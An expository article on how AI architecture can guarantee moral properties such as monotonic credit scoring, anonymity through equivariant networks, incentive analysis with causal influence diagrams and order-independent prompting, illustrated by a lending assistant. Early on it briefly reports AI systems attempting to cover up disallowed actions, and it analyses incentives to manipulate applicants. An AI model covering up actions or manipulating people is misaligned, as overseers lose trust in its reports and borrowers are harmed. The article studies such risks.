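# Moral properties that an AI system's architecture could guarantee without learned values

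## What it means for a structure to guarantee a moral property

A structural guarantee is a statement that an AI system has some property whatever the system has learned, provided that certain assumptions hold. Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs with very many adjustable numbers (parameters) that training fits to data. Developers who want such a system to be honest or fair usually train it on examples of good conduct or reward the answers that human raters prefer. The preferences and moral judgements that a system acquires from data, feedback or reward are its learned values. A different approach is to build the moral property into the system's architecture, the parts that designers fix and training does not change. These include the inputs that designers withhold, the symmetries of the network, the filters on its actions, the form of its objective and the wiring between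 its components.

Interest in architecture comes from doubts about how reliable learned values are and how well they carry over to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post on research plans at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's Claude models and other AI systems have "engaged in notable instances of unwanted behavior", including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a model scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether a middle phase of its training used documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI.

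### Learned behaviour and built-in behaviour

Credit scoring shows the difference on a small scale. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained models on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users to predict who would default on a payment. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve for each input: f(x) = c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … Training sets the shape of each curve. One experiment used two inputs, marital status and how many months behind on repayments a person was in April. Trained without constraints, the model gave people who were five or six months overdue a lower predicted risk than people who were two or three months overdue. The training data held only 122 examples of people three or more months late, and the curve fit the noise in them. A larger sample might have produced a sensible curve, but nothing in the model's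 structure prevented it from lowering a person's predicted risk for being further behind.

Wang and Gupta then trained the same kind of model under a monotonicity constraint, which requires the predicted risk to rise or stay level as lateness grows. The training procedure keeps the repayment curve within the permitted shapes. Paying later changes only one term of the sum, and that term cannot fall, so no applicant can improve a score by paying late. Wang and Gupta point out that this effect does not depend on the distribution of the data, so the usual worry about whether good behaviour on test cases will extend to new ones does not arise. They call the result an "implicit ethical agent", the philosopher James Moor's term for a machine that complies with a moral rule because of how it is built, without representing the rule.

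Constraints of this kind can reduce performance on the task. With two inputs, accuracy on new cases was 81.55% without the constraint and 81.60% with it. With all 24 inputs, adding six constraints lowered accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to the randomness of the sample, since accuracy on the training data hardly changed. On a test set of about 6,000 people, the drop amounts to about 70 extra mistakes, so their explanation is plausible, but so is a small real loss of accuracy. They also warn that such constraints may lower test accuracy if the training and test data are biased. This can happen because the recorded outcomes reflect a prejudice that the constrained model does not reproduce.

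A model can have a property without its structure guaranteeing it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that monotonicity should be a general requirement for credit models, and uses a neural network that satisfies it for six of ten variables. Training penalizes violations, checks whether any remain, and repeats with a higher penalty until the check finds none. The assurance that the finished network is monotonic in those variables comes from the check, so it extends only as far as the check did, and anyone who retrains the network has to check again.

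### The form of every guarantee

A few terms from the theory of decision-making make the idea precise. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of the agent's task, made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a bank's software agent, a state might be an applicant's file together with the correspondence so far, and an action might be to request a document or send a letter. The transition probabilities then describe how applicants are likely to respond, and the reward is the number that training pushes up, such as the count of repaid loans. Write θ for the learned parameters and π_θ for the policy that they produce. A structural guarantee then has this form:

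*If assumptions A hold, then for every θ the policy π_θ has property P.*

Because P must hold for every θ, the guarantee covers parameters produced by bad data, by an attacker who tampered with the training, or by later retraining. A test of a finished system, however thorough, covers only one θ. But the guarantee depends entirely on A, and P may be narrower than the moral demand behind it. In the credit model, P compares two people who differ only in lateness. If late payment also changes another input, such as the size of the outstanding bill, the model may still reward late payment through that input. Wang and Gupta warn that designers must identify and constrain all the relevant features, and that the method does not directly apply to inputs with no natural order, such as photographs or addresses.

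When a rule contains an ordinary word, a proof that a system follows the rule assumes that the system applies the word correctly. The component that translates raw situations into the rule's terms is called the labelling function. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a study of how to state security policies formally, discusses the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The formal version of the rule relies on two tests, isFileRead and isNetworkWrite, which report whether a given state is a file read or a network write. An operating system can perform both tests reliably. A rule against misleading letters would need a test for "misleading", and the only practical one may be another trained model. If that test fails to identify a misleading letter, the system can send it even though the proof remains valid.

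### A lending assistant

A lending assistant is a useful test case because its work involves both decisions about people and conversations with them. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications, recommend approval or refusal to a loan officer, and write to applicants. The model has access to names, addresses, income records and past correspondence. Its training rewards it when applicants accept loan offers.

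People would make at least six moral demands on such a system. It should be impartial, so that an applicant's ethnicity makes no difference to the recommendation. It should not deceive applicants, for instance by giving a false reason for a refusal. It should never perform certain acts, and it should do little harm through bad loans. It should not manipulate people into borrowing. And it should keep confidences, so that nothing in one customer's file affects what another customer can read.

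An inspector would have to look at something different to check each of these demands, and what the inspector must look at largely determines which mechanism could guarantee it.

| What must be inspected | Example for the lending assistant |
|---|---|
| One action | It never threatens an applicant with legal action. |
| One whole run | No refusal goes out before a loan officer has reviewed the file. |
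| A comparison of two runs | Two applications that differ only in the applicant's name receive the same recommendation. |
| An average over runs | On average, fewer than one applicant in a hundred receives an unaffordable loan. |
| The agent's incentives | Frightening an applicant into borrowing is not a way for the assistant to score higher. |

A run, or trace, is the full sequence of states a system passes through. Clarkson and Schneider define a trace property as a set of permitted runs, which a system satisfies when every run it can produce is in the set. The simplest example is a ban on one type of action. Theorists further divide trace properties into safety properties, which forbid bad events, and liveness properties, which require good ones. "No refusal before review" is a safety property, and a breach of it happens at an identifiable moment, when a filter can still stop the refusal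 letter. "Every appeal eventually receives an answer" is a liveness property, and a filter can never detect a breach of it because an unanswered appeal could still be answered later.

Impartiality and confidentiality depend on how a system's runs compare with one another. To judge whether a refusal was impartial, an inspector must know what the same application would have received under another name. The standard example in computer security is noninterference, the requirement that changing a protected input makes no difference to a specified output. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" for requirements on the whole set of a system's runs. Engineers had long used temporal logics to write rules about sequences of events, but Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, observe that the standard ones refer to one run at a time and so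 cannot express many such requirements. They introduce logics in which a rule can refer to several runs at once.

Rules that compare runs are also more fragile than rules about single runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If the program is narrowed so that it always outputs the secret, it breaks the policy, even though every remaining run was already possible before. Narrowing a program cannot break a rule about single runs, because removing runs cannot add a bad one. Training also narrows what a system does, so it may make an impartial system partial without ever producing an individually objectionable decision, unless the architecture secures impartiality for every θ.

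Limits on harm usually concern averages. Clarkson and Schneider contrast a policy that requires a mean response time below one second in each run with one that requires it over all runs. A system with a few very slow runs fails the first policy but can still pass the second. Similarly, a lending system can have a low average rate of ruinous loans and still ruin particular people. An average over all runs is also a hyperproperty, but checking it requires probabilities, whereas checking impartiality between two applications requires only the two results.

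Fairness in every paired comparison also does not guarantee fairness on average. Wang and Gupta imagine a college that scores students by their hours of extracurricular activity and by whether their school is rich or poor, with a constraint that a student from a poor school never scores below a student from a rich school with the same hours. Students from rich schools can still score higher on average if they do more activities. Wang and Gupta prove that, for non-negative scores, the rich-school average is at most C times the poor-school average. C is the largest ratio, at any level of activity, of the share of rich-school students at that level to the share of poor-school students at that level. Conversely, a model with equal group averages can violate the paired comparison by any amount, so a designer who wants both kinds of fairness has to require both.

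### Incentives and causal influence diagrams

None of these checks works well for manipulation. A letter that stresses the risk of having no savings might be frank advice, or it might stress the risk because frightened applicants borrow more. The two cases differ in whether the letter's effect on the applicant's state of mind helps the assistant score. That depends on the assistant's objective and the causal structure of the task, which a causal influence diagram shows.

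A causal influence diagram is a network of nodes and arrows without loops. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes decision nodes, which the agent sets, utility nodes, which make up its score, and chance nodes for everything else. Arrows stand for causal influence, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. A small diagram of the lending assistant has five nodes. The applicant's file has an arrow into the letter, which is the decision. The letter and the applicant's earlier opinion of borrowing both have arrows into the applicant's current opinion. That opinion has an arrow into the score, which counts accepted loans. The letter also has an arrow directly into the score, since a better offer attracts more takers without changing anyone's opinion.

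An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can score higher on its objective by influencing that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) defines this formally. Let D be the agent's decision, X the variable and U the score. For an alternative decision d, U(X_d) is the score the agent would get if it kept D but X took the value it would have had under d. In the example, the assistant sends its usual letter, but the applicant's opinion is what a different letter would have made it. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation with non-zero probability and some d for which the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U.

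Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the score. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score, so U(X_d) always equals U. If there is such a path, they construct a case in which each variable on it is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it, so the score equals the decision. The only optimal decision is then 1, but if X instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, the score would fall to 0.

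In the lending diagram, the letter affects the applicant's opinion, which affects the score, so the assistant may have a control incentive over that opinion. It has no control incentive over the applicant's earlier opinion, because the letter cannot affect it, even though changing it would be useful. If the diagram also had a node for the applicant's trust in banks, which the letter affects but which does not affect the score, the assistant would have no control incentive over that trust, yet its letters could still damage it badly. The theorem rules out influence as a means to a higher score but does not rule out side effects.

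A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, so *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), which calls the same idea an "instrumental control incentive", can draw conclusions without knowing how strong any influence is. Finding a path shows only that some set of numbers would create the incentive. The method needs correct arrows, and it cannot rank one incentive against another. The theorem is restricted to one decision, but choosing a whole policy in an MDP counts as one.

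An assistant's conduct may also differ from its incentives, because the definition concerns optimal policies and a half-trained assistant may do things that bring it no reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The distinction matters for deception, the most awkward of the six demands. An inspector can find a falsehood in a letter by comparing it with the facts, but on most accounts a lie also requires an intention to mislead.

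### Whose values the structure contains

"Without learned values" means that the moral content does not come from training. Designers still bring in their own values when they choose a rule, a symmetry or a cost function. Wang and Gupta's examples include giving sicker patients a higher score for organ transplants and treating emergency patients first if they have waited longer. A monotonicity constraint can enforce either principle. But when the sicker patient arrived later, the two principles conflict, and somebody has to decide how much each should count because the mathematics does not determine this.

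Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, calls this kind of work "ethics in AI" and defines it as the study of how to construct systems whose structural characteristics reflect given ethical or political commitments. (Ratti counts training data and the trained model among those characteristics, which is broader than what "architecture" means here.) The commitments are "given" in that they come from outside the engineering. Ratti's example of disagreement over such commitments is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica and the program's maker, Northpointe, disagreed about whether it discriminated, and one side was accused of measuring discrimination with the wrong notion of fairness. A structural guarantee of either notion would not have resolved that disagreement.

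The lending assistant's constraints also depend on moral choices made by people at the bank. They decide that names are irrelevant but income is relevant, although income may reflect past discrimination, and they set the tolerable rate of unaffordable loans. Writing these choices down as constraints makes them easier to find and dispute than preferences spread across a network's parameters. The labelling function is an exception, because much of the moral content can be hidden in how the software defines "unaffordable" or "misleading".

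## Impartiality from symmetry

Part of what people mean by impartiality is a symmetry, and designers can build symmetries into a network. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for voting between two options that meets four conditions. One of them, which economists now call anonymity, requires the result to stay the same when two voters exchange ballots. Welfare economists also apply this condition to outcomes. Under it, a situation where Ann has 5 units of well-being and Ben has 1 is exactly as good as one where Ann has 1 and Ben has 5. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that treating two people differently requires a reason based on some difference in their natures or circumstances, beyond the fact that they are different individuals.

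Suppose a bank's model receives a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with one record for each applicant, and let σ be a permutation (a rearrangement) of the list. When an output concerns the whole group, such as the total to set aside for loans, anonymity is invariance: f(σx) = f(x). When the model gives each applicant a separate output, such as a score, anonymity is equivariance: f(σx) = σf(x). If Ann's and Ben's records trade places in the list, their scores trade places too, so each applicant keeps the same score.

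The definition extends to agents that act over time. Chen and Zhang (2024), in *E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study Markov games, which extend the MDP to several agents. A game is symmetric if transforming its states, actions and observations together leaves its rules unchanged, and relabelling interchangeable agents is one such transformation. They prove that a symmetric game has an optimal policy that respects the symmetry. So if the agents in a task are interchangeable, anonymity does not lower the best achievable score, although training may fail to find a policy that achieves it.

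### Three ways to build in anonymity

The simplest method is to share parameters. The model scores every applicant with the same function, yᵢ = g(xᵢ), so rearranging the list rearranges the scores in the same way, whatever g has learned. However, g takes only one record at a time, so it can estimate whether Ann will repay but cannot divide a limited fund between Ann and Ben, which requires comparing them.

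Pooling lets a network compare records without depending on their order. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer et al., 2017) proposed networks of the form f(x) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)), which apply a learned function φ to each record, add up the results and pass the total to a second learned function ρ. A sum is the same in any order, so the output is invariant for every φ and ρ. To get one output per applicant, a designer can feed the total back in beside each record: yᵢ = g(xᵢ, φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)). Suppose a fund holds 20,000 dollars and two applicants ask for 10,000 and 30,000. The total is 40,000, so a proportional rule gives each applicant half of the request, 5,000 and 15,000, in whichever order they appear. The paper also proved that every invariant function of finite sets can be written as ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)) if the elements come from a countable collection. In principle, then, pooling can represent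 any anonymous decision about such sets, though φ and ρ may have to be very complicated.

A third method, group averaging, works with a model that is sensitive to order, as language models often are. The designer runs the model on every ordering of the list, puts each set of results back into the original order, and takes the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/n!) Σ_σ σ⁻¹f(σx)

Suppose a model estimates which of two applicants, a and b, is the better risk. When the list runs a, b, it gives a 0.7 and b 0.3. When the list runs b, a, it gives b 0.6 and a 0.4. Each applicant scores higher when listed first. Averaging over both orders gives a (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 and b (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. These averages don't depend on the starting order, because the same two runs are averaged either way. The general proof uses the same fact. For any permutation τ, the averaged model's output f̄(τx) is the mean of σ⁻¹f(στx)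 over all orderings σ. Let μ = στ, so that σ⁻¹ = τμ⁻¹. As σ runs through all the orderings, so does μ, and the mean therefore equals τf̄(x).

Averaging can also improve predictions. Chlon and Chlon (2026) show in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* that when the task is symmetric, averaging over the symmetry never increases log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true answer. In the example, if a is the better risk, the two separate runs have a mean loss of 0.64 and the averaged model has a loss of 0.60. If b is the better risk, the figures are 0.86 and 0.80.

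Averaging over every ordering takes two runs for two applicants but 3,628,800 for ten. A designer can average over a random sample of orderings instead, but the result still depends somewhat on order. Another option is to sort the records by a fixed rule, such as income, before the model reads them. This needs only one run and is exactly anonymous unless two records tie. However, a small change in one person's income can then move that person past a neighbour in the list and abruptly change both scores.

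### Two identical applicants and one loan

Suppose two applicants have identical records and the bank has money for one loan. No deterministic equivariant rule f can choose between them. Let x = (u, u) be the pair of records, and let τ swap the two positions. Then τx = x, so f(x) = f(τx) = τf(x). Swapping the two outputs therefore changes nothing, so they must be equal, and either both applicants get a loan or neither does.

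*Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2023) proves that, in general, the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetries of its input. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benzene, a ring-shaped molecule that looks the same after a sixth of a turn. A rotation-equivariant network cannot convert benzene into dichlorobenzene, because that would require treating some positions on the ring differently from others.

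Exact ties can matter in practice because many inputs are discrete. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that ties have measure zero among inputs that vary continuously, so a randomly drawn input of that kind would almost never contain one. Their result does not apply to discrete inputs, such as the rounded incomes and ticked boxes that fill loan applications. A network can also create ties internally, since a common type of layer replaces every negative number with zero and so erases differences between records.

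Suppose that the output of an equivariant network never changes by more than k times the change in its input. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh show that a permutation then changes the output by at most k times as much as it changes the input. For two applicants with records x₁ and x₂ and scores y₁ and y₂, this reduces to |y₁ − y₂| ≤ k‖x₁ − x₂‖. Applicants with similar records therefore get similar scores, which is a version of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. The guarantee covers only the scores, so if the bank approves everyone above a cutoff, two almost identical applicants can still get different decisions.

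A lottery avoids the impossibility. The rule gives each applicant the loan with probability one half. Swapping the applicants leaves these probabilities unchanged, although each single draw favours one person. Lawrence and colleagues prove that an equivariant network can produce any equivariant distribution if it receives suitable random inputs. When an input has symmetries, their method picks one of the equivalent arrangements at random and attaches it to the input as an extra label, so the network can tell the tied parts apart. For the two applicants, this amounts to drawing lots for who counts as first. An inspector then has to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes, because two fair draws can have different winners.

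Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose a deterministic alternative to random tie-breaking called relaxed equivariance, which requires the output to transform correctly only up to changes that leave the input the same. This condition allows a rule that always gives the loan to whichever of two applicants with identical records is listed first. Such a choice is harmless for a molecule, because the possible results are the same molecule turned to different angles. It matters morally for the applicants, because they are different people and the one lower on the list would lose every time.

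Past loan files will also contain cases in which an officer approved only one of two matching applications. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) notes that equivariance helps when asymmetries in the data are random noise, since the network cannot fit them. For the same reason, an equivariant lending model cannot learn an officer's favouritism between people whose records match.

### Fairness within a team

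Anonymity is harder to satisfy when agents work together, because an efficient team often gives its members different jobs. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021) studies this in a chase where three pursuers try to catch one evader, which flees by a fixed rule. Each pursuer chooses a heading at every step. The pursuers earn 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 points for every step without one.

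Exact team fairness means that I(R; Z) = 0, where R is the list of the agents' individual rewards and Z is the list of their identities or other sensitive attributes. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only if the two are independent. In the experiment, the score is the difference between the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the actual distribution of captures and that of an even one. The score is 0 if each of the three pursuers makes a third of the captures, and log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, if one pursuer makes them all.

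The method, Fairness through Equivariance (Fair-E), gives every agent's policy network the same parameters. Three theorems are meant to show that this produces exact team fairness. They assume that the agents are identical in everything that affects performance, such as speed, and that their starting positions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping two agents' positions doesn't change the probability of a start.

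According to the first theorem, shared parameters make the joint policy equivariant, meaning that if two agents swap positions, their actions swap too. The proof needs a condition that the theorem omits. The theorem holds if each policy receives its own agent's position separately and ignores the order of the others, which pooling would ensure. Otherwise, a policy might always follow the first teammate on its list, and swapping two teammates would then change the agent's action even though all three agents use the same parameters.

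According to the second theorem, the team is as likely to get from state s₁ to state s_T in T steps as from the swapped version of s₁ to the swapped version of s_T. The proof is sound. At each step, matching actions are equally likely because of equivariance, and matching transitions are equally likely because the agents are identical. Multiplying these probabilities along each path and summing over all paths gives the result. The result also holds with the evader, because its escape rule adds up one term per pursuer and each term depends only on that pursuer's distance and direction.

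The third theorem concludes that equivariant policies are exactly fair. From the second, Grupen and colleagues derive P(R = r | Z = z) = P(R = σr | Z = σz) for every reward list r and every assignment of identities z. They then infer that R and Z are independent, which does not follow. A rule that always awards the capture to the agent whose identity is "1" satisfies the equation, since moving the identity to another position moves the reward with it, yet identity determines reward completely. The conclusion does hold if we also assume that neither the policies nor the environment use identity as an input. With exchangeable starts, every reward list is then as likely as any rearrangement of it, so each pursuer has the same chance of making the capture, and its reward is independent of its identity.

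In the experiment, the evader's speed stayed at 1.0 while the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training episodes. Grupen and colleagues then tested the trained teams at a series of fixed speeds, with 100 runs for each of five random seeds. Pursuers that were rewarded only for their own captures never learned to cooperate, and their success dropped once they were no faster than the evader. Pursuers that shared all rewards stayed successful at speeds as low as half the evader's. They divided the work, with two of them herding the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. It is debatable whether this is unfair, because the inequality was in who made the captures, and every member received the team's full reward during training.

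Fair-E spread the captures almost evenly among the pursuers, but its success rate collapsed once they were slower than about 90% of the evader's speed. At those speeds no pursuer can catch the evader in a straight chase, so the pursuers need to take on different roles. Grupen and colleagues explain that agents with shared parameters all respond to a given state in the same way, whereas roles require them to respond differently.

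That explanation is incomplete, because equivariance permits roles that depend on position. For example, all three pursuers can divide the work by following the same rule, "the pursuer nearest the evader waits while the other two drive." If their starting positions are exchangeable, each pursuer would wait equally often. Chen and Zhang's theorem also implies that a symmetric game has a symmetric optimal policy. The collapse therefore probably reflects the difficulty of learning or representing such a policy more than any conflict between anonymity and teamwork. Near ties may add to the difficulty, because a smooth equivariant network gives almost the same role to pursuers in almost equivalent positions.

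A softer version, Fair-ER, gives each agent its own parameters and adds a training penalty for acting differently from its teammates. The penalty averages 1 − cos(difference in headings), which is 0 for the same heading and 2 for opposite ones, and a weight λ sets its strength. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team kept its success rate until its speed fell to 0.7, though captures were spread slightly less evenly among the agents. With λ = 1.0, it did worse than Fair-E. Fairness had little or no effect on the number of captures at speeds down to about 0.8, but below that, every gain in fairness reduced it. These figures come from a single game with three agents, so the thresholds have no wider significance. Fair-ER also loses the structural guarantee, because training can still produce an unequal team if the rewards favor one.

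Other researchers constrain outcomes directly instead of changing the architecture. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues object that anonymous measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, hide which agents lose out. Their training rule limits an index based on how far agents fall outside a tolerance band around the average outcome. In two cooperative games, the rule lowered this index while total returns stayed about the same. The index measures how unevenly the deviations are spread over the agents and ignores their direction, so a low value does not establish that outcomes are nearly equal. If one of two agents gets 10 and the other gets 0, both are 5 away from the average, and the index is zero.

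### What built-in symmetry costs

Most evidence on how symmetry affects performance comes from physical tasks, where the symmetry is rotation or reflection. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to anonymity, but it covers far larger models and datasets than the fairness experiments do.

Building symmetry into a network can greatly speed up multi-agent learning. In *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance* (2024), McClellan, Haghani and colleagues trained teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. On one set of battles, their rotation-equivariant network reached a 40% win rate after about 1.25 million training steps. A standard graph network, which ignores the order of the agents but has no rotational symmetry, needed about 5 million steps to reach the same rate. A plain network with neither symmetry never got past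 about 30% in 10 million steps. The graph network's lead over the plain one fits the idea that anonymity itself speeds up learning, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

Symmetry can also hinder an agent early in training. McClellan and colleagues found that an untrained network of an existing equivariant design tends to output an agent's own position as its action. In a navigation task, the agents therefore began by moving away from the centre and from their goals. Adding a learned term removed this bias while preserving the symmetry under rotation and reflection.

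Some researchers expect such advantages to disappear as data and computing power grow, because a large model can learn the symmetry for itself. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated collisions between rigid objects, comparing a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Training used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With equal computation, the equivariant model's error was about half as large. In the fitted curves, the advantage falls from a factor of about 2.3 at the bottom of that range to 1.8 at the top, but the uncertainty is too wide to establish that it shrinks. The comparison also counts theoretical operations, and in practice the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. Both models ignored the order of their inputs, so the experiment does not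 measure the value of permutation symmetry.

When data were scarce, the equivariant model's lead was much larger. The standard transformer caught up when Brehmer and colleagues used data augmentation (training on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples) and let it make thousands of passes through the data. They report that the developers of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, also relied on augmentation after finding no benefit in an equivariant architecture. But *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a later study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, found that equivariance matters more as models grow. The benefit of equivariance seems to depend on the task, and none of these experiments comes near the 10²⁵ or so operations that Brehmer and colleagues give for the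 largest language models of 2024.

A moral guarantee requires more than accuracy. A lender could train a model on reshuffled lists of applicants until it predicted as well as an anonymous model, and it might still treat some lists differently when they were reordered. Chlon and Chlon show that this can happen even with unlimited symmetric data and perfect training, if the model is too small. Their main case is the attention head, the part of a transformer that compares two items, which it does using a fixed number k of products, called the head dimension.

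Suppose a head has to recognize whether two entries in a file concern the same applicant, out of ten interchangeable applicants. It could use one direction that all the applicants share and nine contrasts between them. A symmetric head must use all nine contrasts or none, since using only some would favour some applicants. If it has room for only six directions (k = 6), it cannot fit the nine contrasts, so it cannot tell the applicants apart. An unrestricted head of the same size can keep the shared direction and five contrasts. It predicts better by treating some applicants, or some pairs of them, differently from the rest.

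Chlon and Chlon calculate that staying symmetric increases log loss by (Uₖ − Iₖ)/(2σ²). Uₖ is the signal in the k strongest directions, Iₖ is the signal in the best set of whole blocks that fits within k directions, and σ² is the noise variance. In the example, if the shared direction is the strongest and each contrast carries signal s, the increase is 5s/(2σ²). It falls to zero at k = 10, when all the blocks fit.

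The formula is exact for heads trained by squared error. Real transformers use a different attention rule, softmax, and a larger head may not remove the disadvantage of requiring symmetry under that rule. In tests with rotations, when attention was concentrated on relatively few items, asymmetric heads beat every symmetric head made of whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes tested. The result does not apply when a system processes one record at a time, so scoring each applicant with a shared function avoids this disadvantage.

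Imposing symmetry can also reduce accuracy if the data are not symmetric. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) examines datasets in which an example and its transformed version are not equally common, and warns that ignoring the difference may discard useful information. If a bank's branches send in their files with the safest applicants first, position in the list helps to predict default. An anonymous model, which ignores position, cannot use that information and loses some accuracy.

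### What anonymity leaves open

Anonymity rules out one reason for treating people differently, but it sets no minimum standard for how well the model treats them. A rule that refuses or insults every applicant in the same way is perfectly equivariant. Team fairness has the same limitation. In the chase, even the teams without built-in symmetry scored as fair at low speeds, because nobody was catching anything.

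The guarantee also covers only the people on the list. Someone the bank's advertising never reached has no record to permute, and neither does a tenant whose landlord will raise the rent to repay a loan. The designers decide who counts as a party to the decision when they define the input, and the theorems hold whatever they choose.

Anonymity also does not determine which differences between people justify treating them differently. Grupen and colleagues call a variable non-sensitive if it affects an agent's performance, and sensitive if it should not affect it. They treat speed as non-sensitive and identity as sensitive, which is uncontroversial for simulated pursuers. For loan applicants, deciding whether income, postcode and employment history are sensitive would require a judgement. The paper's theorems also assume that agents do not differ in any non-sensitive variable, but loan applicants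 nearly always do.

The most serious gap is that equivariance does not restrict which details in a record a model can use. When a permutation moves Ann's record to another place in the list, everything in the record moves with it, including her name and any sign of her ethnicity. A model that refuses every applicant with a certain surname can therefore be equivariant, just as the rule that always rewards agent "1" satisfies the equation behind the third theorem. Shared parameters, pooling and averaging all allow such a model. To exclude it, the designers must also ensure that changing only the name in a record does not change the decision.

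## Hiding irrelevant features from language-model decisions

A language model may change its decision when two applicants' files appear in the opposite order, or when one applicant has a different name. Both effects follow from how the model processes text. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers repeatedly update each token's vector using a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors. Because a sum doesn't depend on order, attention alone could not distinguish "the bank owes Ann" from "Ann owes the bank", so designers add information about token order.

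*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to two components. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the position encoding makes the attention weights depend on the tokens' positions. If Ann's file comes before Ben's, the model can use Ann's file when processing Ben's, but not the reverse. Names are processed like any other content, so "James Smith" and "Jamal Washington" have different vectors, and nothing in the architecture stops training from attaching different expectations to them.

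Larger models tend to be less sensitive to position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through the four positions of multiple-choice questions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap reached 56.9 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, answering without extended reasoning, it ranged from 1.5 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering had almost no gap. However, the gap compares average accuracy, so it can miss the effect of order on individual decisions, such as whether to reject an applicant. A model could score 90% in every position while getting different questions right each time.

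### Removing order from the computation

Set-Based Prompting, introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), makes a trained transformer ignore the order of chosen passages. It changes the position numbers and the attention mask but not the model's parameters. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens of instructions, then Ann's file of 100 tokens, Ben's of 80, and a final question. Normally Ann's file would occupy positions 21 to 120 and Ben's 121 to 200. Under Set-Based Prompting, both files start at position 21, and the question starts at 121, after the longer file. The mask lets each file's tokens draw on the instructions and on earlier tokens in the same file, but not on the other file. Tokens in the question can draw on everything before them.

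If the files trade places, every token keeps its position number and can draw on the same tokens as before, so its weighted sum has the same terms. McIlroy-Young and colleagues use this to prove that the output of an attention layer does not depend on the order of the files. The other operations in a transformer treat each token separately, so the result holds through all the layers, whatever the model has learned. The proof covers only the order of the files. If the bank labels them "Applicant 1" and "Applicant 2", the guarantee no longer holds, because the numbers put the order back into the text.

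A drawback of Set-Based Prompting is that the model has to process text in an arrangement that was absent from its training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave eight models a common-sense test twice, once with the answer options in normal order and once with them reversed. For all but one model, accuracy under Set-Based Prompting was between the share of questions answered correctly in both orders and the share answered correctly in at least one. This range is wide, so the standard is lenient. In a stricter test that used all 24 orders of four options for comparison, the Llama 2 models did at least as well under Set-Based Prompting as in their typical orders, but the newer Llama 3 models did about as badly as in their worst order.

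Further training can remove the loss of accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained two versions of Llama-2-7b on questions in the new format. On a test not used in training, both models then answered more questions correctly with Set-Based Prompting than they had previously answered correctly in at least one of two orders. Accuracy rose when the training objective required the right answer to score higher than the best wrong one by a margin, but fell when the objective rewarded only the probability of the right answer.

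Set-Based Prompting also prevents the model from comparing the files until it reaches the question. The method of Wang and colleagues, PINE (position-invariant inference), lets every file draw on every other. It works in three steps:

1. The mask allows attention between files in both directions, while tokens within a file still see only earlier tokens of that file.
2. When the model updates the tokens in Ann's file, it numbers the positions as if Ann's file came last.
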